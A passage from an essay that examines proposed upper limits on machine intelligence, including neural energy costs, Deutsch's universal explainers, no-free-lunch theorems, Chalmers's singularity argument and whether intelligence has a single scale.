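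Miles himself worries that AI will lack compassion. He says only one species in more than a billion has escaped what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "a world without compassion". He concludes that if developers imitate biology, with artificial neural networks or competition between programs, a generally intelligent machine is a billion times more likely to lack compassion than to have it.

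The number is meaningless because species are not a billion independent attempts at the same thing, and AI is not another such attempt. By the same reasoning, the odds against a machine that could write a sonnet would also have been a billion to one, since only one species writes them. De Waal himself spent much of his career documenting empathy in apes, such as chimpanzees that console the loser of a fight. The good reasons to worry about AI systems' goals come from how developers train the systems and how the systems behave. The worry also presupposes that machines could become highly intelligent, so Miles's argument hardly supports an upper limit on AI.

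### Five proposed limits

Other writers have looked for limits in physics, logic or the human mind.

| Proposed limit | What it assumes | Does it apply to machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Culture stops selection for intelligence | Selection acted on intelligence only through small natural groups | No |
| Brains cannot grow or speed up without high costs | Intelligence has to run on nerve cells | No, though computers have physical limits of their own |
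| People can already explain anything explicable | The ability to explain is all or nothing | Yes, but machines could still be faster and remember more |
| Human minds are closed to some questions | Human concepts cannot be extended far enough | Not necessarily to the same questions |
| Nothing can be best at everything | Improvement in one task always costs something in another | Yes, but the limit could be far above the human level |

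Penrose's limit would apply to every digital computer, but it depends on his disputed argument from Gödel's theorem.

### Size, energy and noise

A brain could become more powerful by having more nerve cells or by sending signals between them faster. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) and an updated version, *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the science writer Douglas Fox explains why both take a lot of energy.

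The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Humans have about 86 billion nerve cells. Other great apes have 20 to 40 billion and may already spend eight hours a day looking for food. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks humans could feed a brain with so many cells only because cooking let them get more calories from their food.

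Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain. Thicker nerve fibres carry them faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles the energy it uses and makes signals only about 40 per cent faster. Thicker fibres also take up more space, which pushes the parts of the brain further apart.

Shrinking the cells would bring them closer together, but thin nerve fibres are unreliable. A fibre fires when tiny gates in its membrane open, and heat sometimes opens them at random. A thick fibre has so many gates that one opening at random has no effect. Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that in a fibre about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, a single gate can set off a false signal. The thinnest fibres in the brain are close to this width, and probably fire by accident about six times a second. If they were slightly thinner, they would fire by accident more than a hundred times a second.

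Laughlin expects these costs to produce diminishing returns, not a fixed maximum. They may explain why human brains did not become much larger, but they come from using nerve cells. Computer chips have their own problems with heat and random variation in tiny parts, but engineers can change the design, while evolution has to work with the cells that animals already have. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data centre can use hundreds of millions of watts. Signals travel at about 120 metres a second along the fastest nerve fibres and about 200 million metres a second along an optical fibre. If human intelligence stopped rising because of energy and distance, that is a reason to expect that artificial intelligence could exceed it.

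### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues for a different kind of limit in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. He compares this to computing. Given enough time and memory, a laptop can run any program that a supercomputer can, because both are universal computers, and a machine is either universal or not. Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is also all or nothing, and that humans have it. If so, a machine could think faster than people or remember more, but it could not understand anything that people could never understand.

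A patient person with enough paper could carry out any computer program by hand, but she might have no idea what the program was doing. Deutsch therefore needs a reason beyond the comparison to think that explaining is all or nothing. He can point out that people have come to understand quantum theory and the insides of stars, though nothing in their evolution prepared them to. This shows that human understanding reaches very far, but not that it has no limit.

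Even if Deutsch is right, speed and memory are enough for machines to become superhuman. A machine that reasoned like a good mathematician but a million times faster would do a year's work in about 32 seconds. People might eventually understand all its proofs, but they would rarely be the first to find one.

Deutsch also thinks that machines with human-level intelligence must be possible, because brains are physical systems. He argued in 2012 that AI researchers were making little progress towards them because nobody had a theory of how people create explanations. This argument is much closer to step 5a than to step 5b. He would have to say either that today's systems do not create explanations, or that their developers gave them that ability without understanding it.

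### Questions that people cannot answer

Deutsch's view contradicts cognitive closure, McGinn's idea that human minds cannot grasp the answers to some questions, so nobody can consistently use both as limits on AI. Closure also concerns human concepts, and a machine with different concepts might answer questions that people can't, or fail at questions that people find easy.

Closure could even make step 5b impossible to establish. If people cannot understand how their own intelligence works, they will never have the theory that is supposed to reveal the limit. They might still find out by experiment how intelligent a machine can be.

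### No free lunch

In an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that superintelligence is impossible because every improvement makes something else worse. He starts from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready. Roughly, they proved that if every possible problem counts equally, no search method does better on average than any other, including random search.

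Prediction gives a simple example of the same idea. Suppose a street lamp is either on or off each night, and someone has to predict the third night from the first two. There are eight possible patterns for the three nights. The rule "the same as last night" is right for four of them, and so is "the opposite of last night". If all eight patterns are equally likely, neither rule is better. But a lamp that was broken last night is usually still broken tonight, so on a real street the first rule is right more often.

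The theorems therefore allow one method to be better than another in a world with regular patterns. Legg and Hutter's measure assumes such a world, because it gives more weight to simple environments. Hoel knows about this limitation and relies on a looser principle, that a system which becomes better at some things becomes worse at others. He compares superintelligence to an organism that can be described but could not exist, one that withstands heat better than bacteria from deep-sea vents, multiplies faster than any microbe and hunts better than a pack of killer whales.

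A reader replied below the essay that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, whatever the theorems imply, and that a real limit might be far above the human level. Both points are right. A top athlete may be unable to build more muscle for sprinting without losing endurance, but someone who never exercises can improve at both. Hoel would have to show that human brains, and machines at the human level, are like the athlete and can't get better at some tasks without getting worse at others. The reader also pointed out that software can rearrange itself to suit the task, which an animal's body can hardly do.

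Hoel also defines superintelligence very demandingly, as a single system that would play perfect Go, tell funny stories and factor enormous numbers. Superhuman AI in the sense used here has to beat only the best humans, who face trade-offs too. As evidence, Hoel cited game-playing programs that did well at some computer games and badly at others. He later added a note that individual systems could now do many tasks well, and that he expected AI to equal humans in his lifetime. He still thought true superintelligence was impossible.

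### Chalmers's argument for passing the human level

The failure of these limits does not show that machines will pass the human level, but in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) recounts his argument that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

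Chalmers turned this into a more careful argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010).

(1) There will be AI at the human level.

(2) If there is AI at the human level, there will be AI above it.

(3) If there is AI above the human level, there will be AI that exceeds that level by at least as much as the most intelligent human exceeds a mouse.

(4) So there will be AI far above the human level.

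Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision not to build the machines, prevents it. Chalmers allowed centuries for (1) and decades for each of the next two.

He supports (2) by arguing that people will probably build human-level AI by an extendible method, one they can improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not extendible, because parents can't have a cleverer child by trying harder. Training a neural network has been extendible so far, since developers have repeatedly got better results from larger networks, more data and new kinds of training.

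A system that learned only by imitating people might still level off near the best of them, because it would have nothing better to imitate. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit in 2017 by learning Go from games against itself, without studying any human games. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. But a program can always determine who won a game of Go, and (2) is less certain where nobody can easily judge an answer, as with the choice of a research question.

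Premise (3) is weaker because it depends on how much each generation of machines can improve the next. If each generation is 10 per cent more capable than the last, capability after twenty generations is 1.1^20, or almost seven times the starting level. But if the improvement halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, capability never rises more than about 21 per cent above the start. Chalmers recognised that diminishing returns could block the argument, and nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth.

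The argument assumes very little about consciousness. Chalmers is concerned with what machines can do, so it would not matter here if Searle were right that they understand nothing. One of his reasons for (1) is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to copy in software. This requires physical causes to be enough to produce human behaviour, which Chalmers accepts although he is not a materialist. Egnor would reject it because he thinks an immaterial mind does some of the reasoning. Chalmers's other reason, which Wallace would have rejected, is that evolution produced human intelligence without any planning, so people who can plan should be able to produce it too.

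### Is there one scale?

The calculation with 10 per cent improvements treats intelligence as a quantity, but it is unclear what the 10 per cent would be a percentage of. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless for this reason. He points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each better than people in some ways and worse in others.

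Kelly also asks why humans could not already be at the maximum, since no physical quantity is infinite. But a finite limit can be far above human ability. The speed of light is a limit, and it is about 25 million times the speed of the fastest human sprinter. His statement that AI was not improving exponentially by any measure is out of date, because METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles regularly. He is more convincing when he says that intelligence alone does not produce knowledge. A brilliant machine would still have to wait for cells to grow and for engineers to build particle colliders. These delays would slow medicine and physics much more than mathematics.

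Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful case against a single scale. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that there are too many goals and environments for anyone to weigh them all without arbitrary choices. Suppose a machine scores 9 for mathematics and 2 for handling objects, while a person scores 6 and 8. The person scores higher overall, by 7 to 5.5, if the two abilities count equally, but the machine scores higher, by 7.25 to 6.5, if mathematics counts for three quarters of the total. The ranking depends on the weighting, and nothing about the machine or the person determines which weighting is right.

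They call AI "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses do not go together as they do in people. An image program that mistakes a strawberry for a poodle may still be very capable, just as people who fall for optical illusions are. A high IQ score is also weak evidence that a machine can do other things, because IQ tests were designed for people, whose abilities tend to go together. In *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks it is a mistake to imagine a pure intelligence without the particular goals and limitations of some kind of creature, since human learning depends on things like curiosity and imitation.

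One reply is that abilities may be correlated in machines too. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues compared dozens of language models on standard tests and found that a single underlying score accounted for most of the differences between them. But the tests were all written, and the systems were broadly similar. METR's much shorter time horizons for using a computer screen and making coffee suggest that the pattern does not extend to everything people do.

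A stronger reply is that a comparison does not always need a single scale. If the machine in the example improved to 9 for both abilities, it would be ahead of the person under any weighting. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that researchers can similarly compare a very alien system with people in separate areas, such as planning and scientific ability. They would need only these comparisons to decide whether an AI is superhuman.

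Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that such a system is conceivable, but think a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities is much more likely. They argue that as long as AI works differently from a brain, people will probably remain better at some things. This is plausible and fits the uneven results so far. But a different design only makes it likely that the AI's weaknesses will differ from ours. Its weakest ability could still be better than the best human's. A modern chess program, for example, plays even its worst kind of position better than any grandmaster. Developers also work on weaknesses once they know about them, so some human advantages will probably not last.

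If there is no single scale of intelligence, there is no single human level at which AI could stop, so step 5b also needs rewording. Its defenders would have to name the fields in which machines can't overtake people and explain why. Even a proof that machines could never equal the best human comedians wouldn't rule out superhuman AI, which has to be better than people in nearly all fields, not every field.
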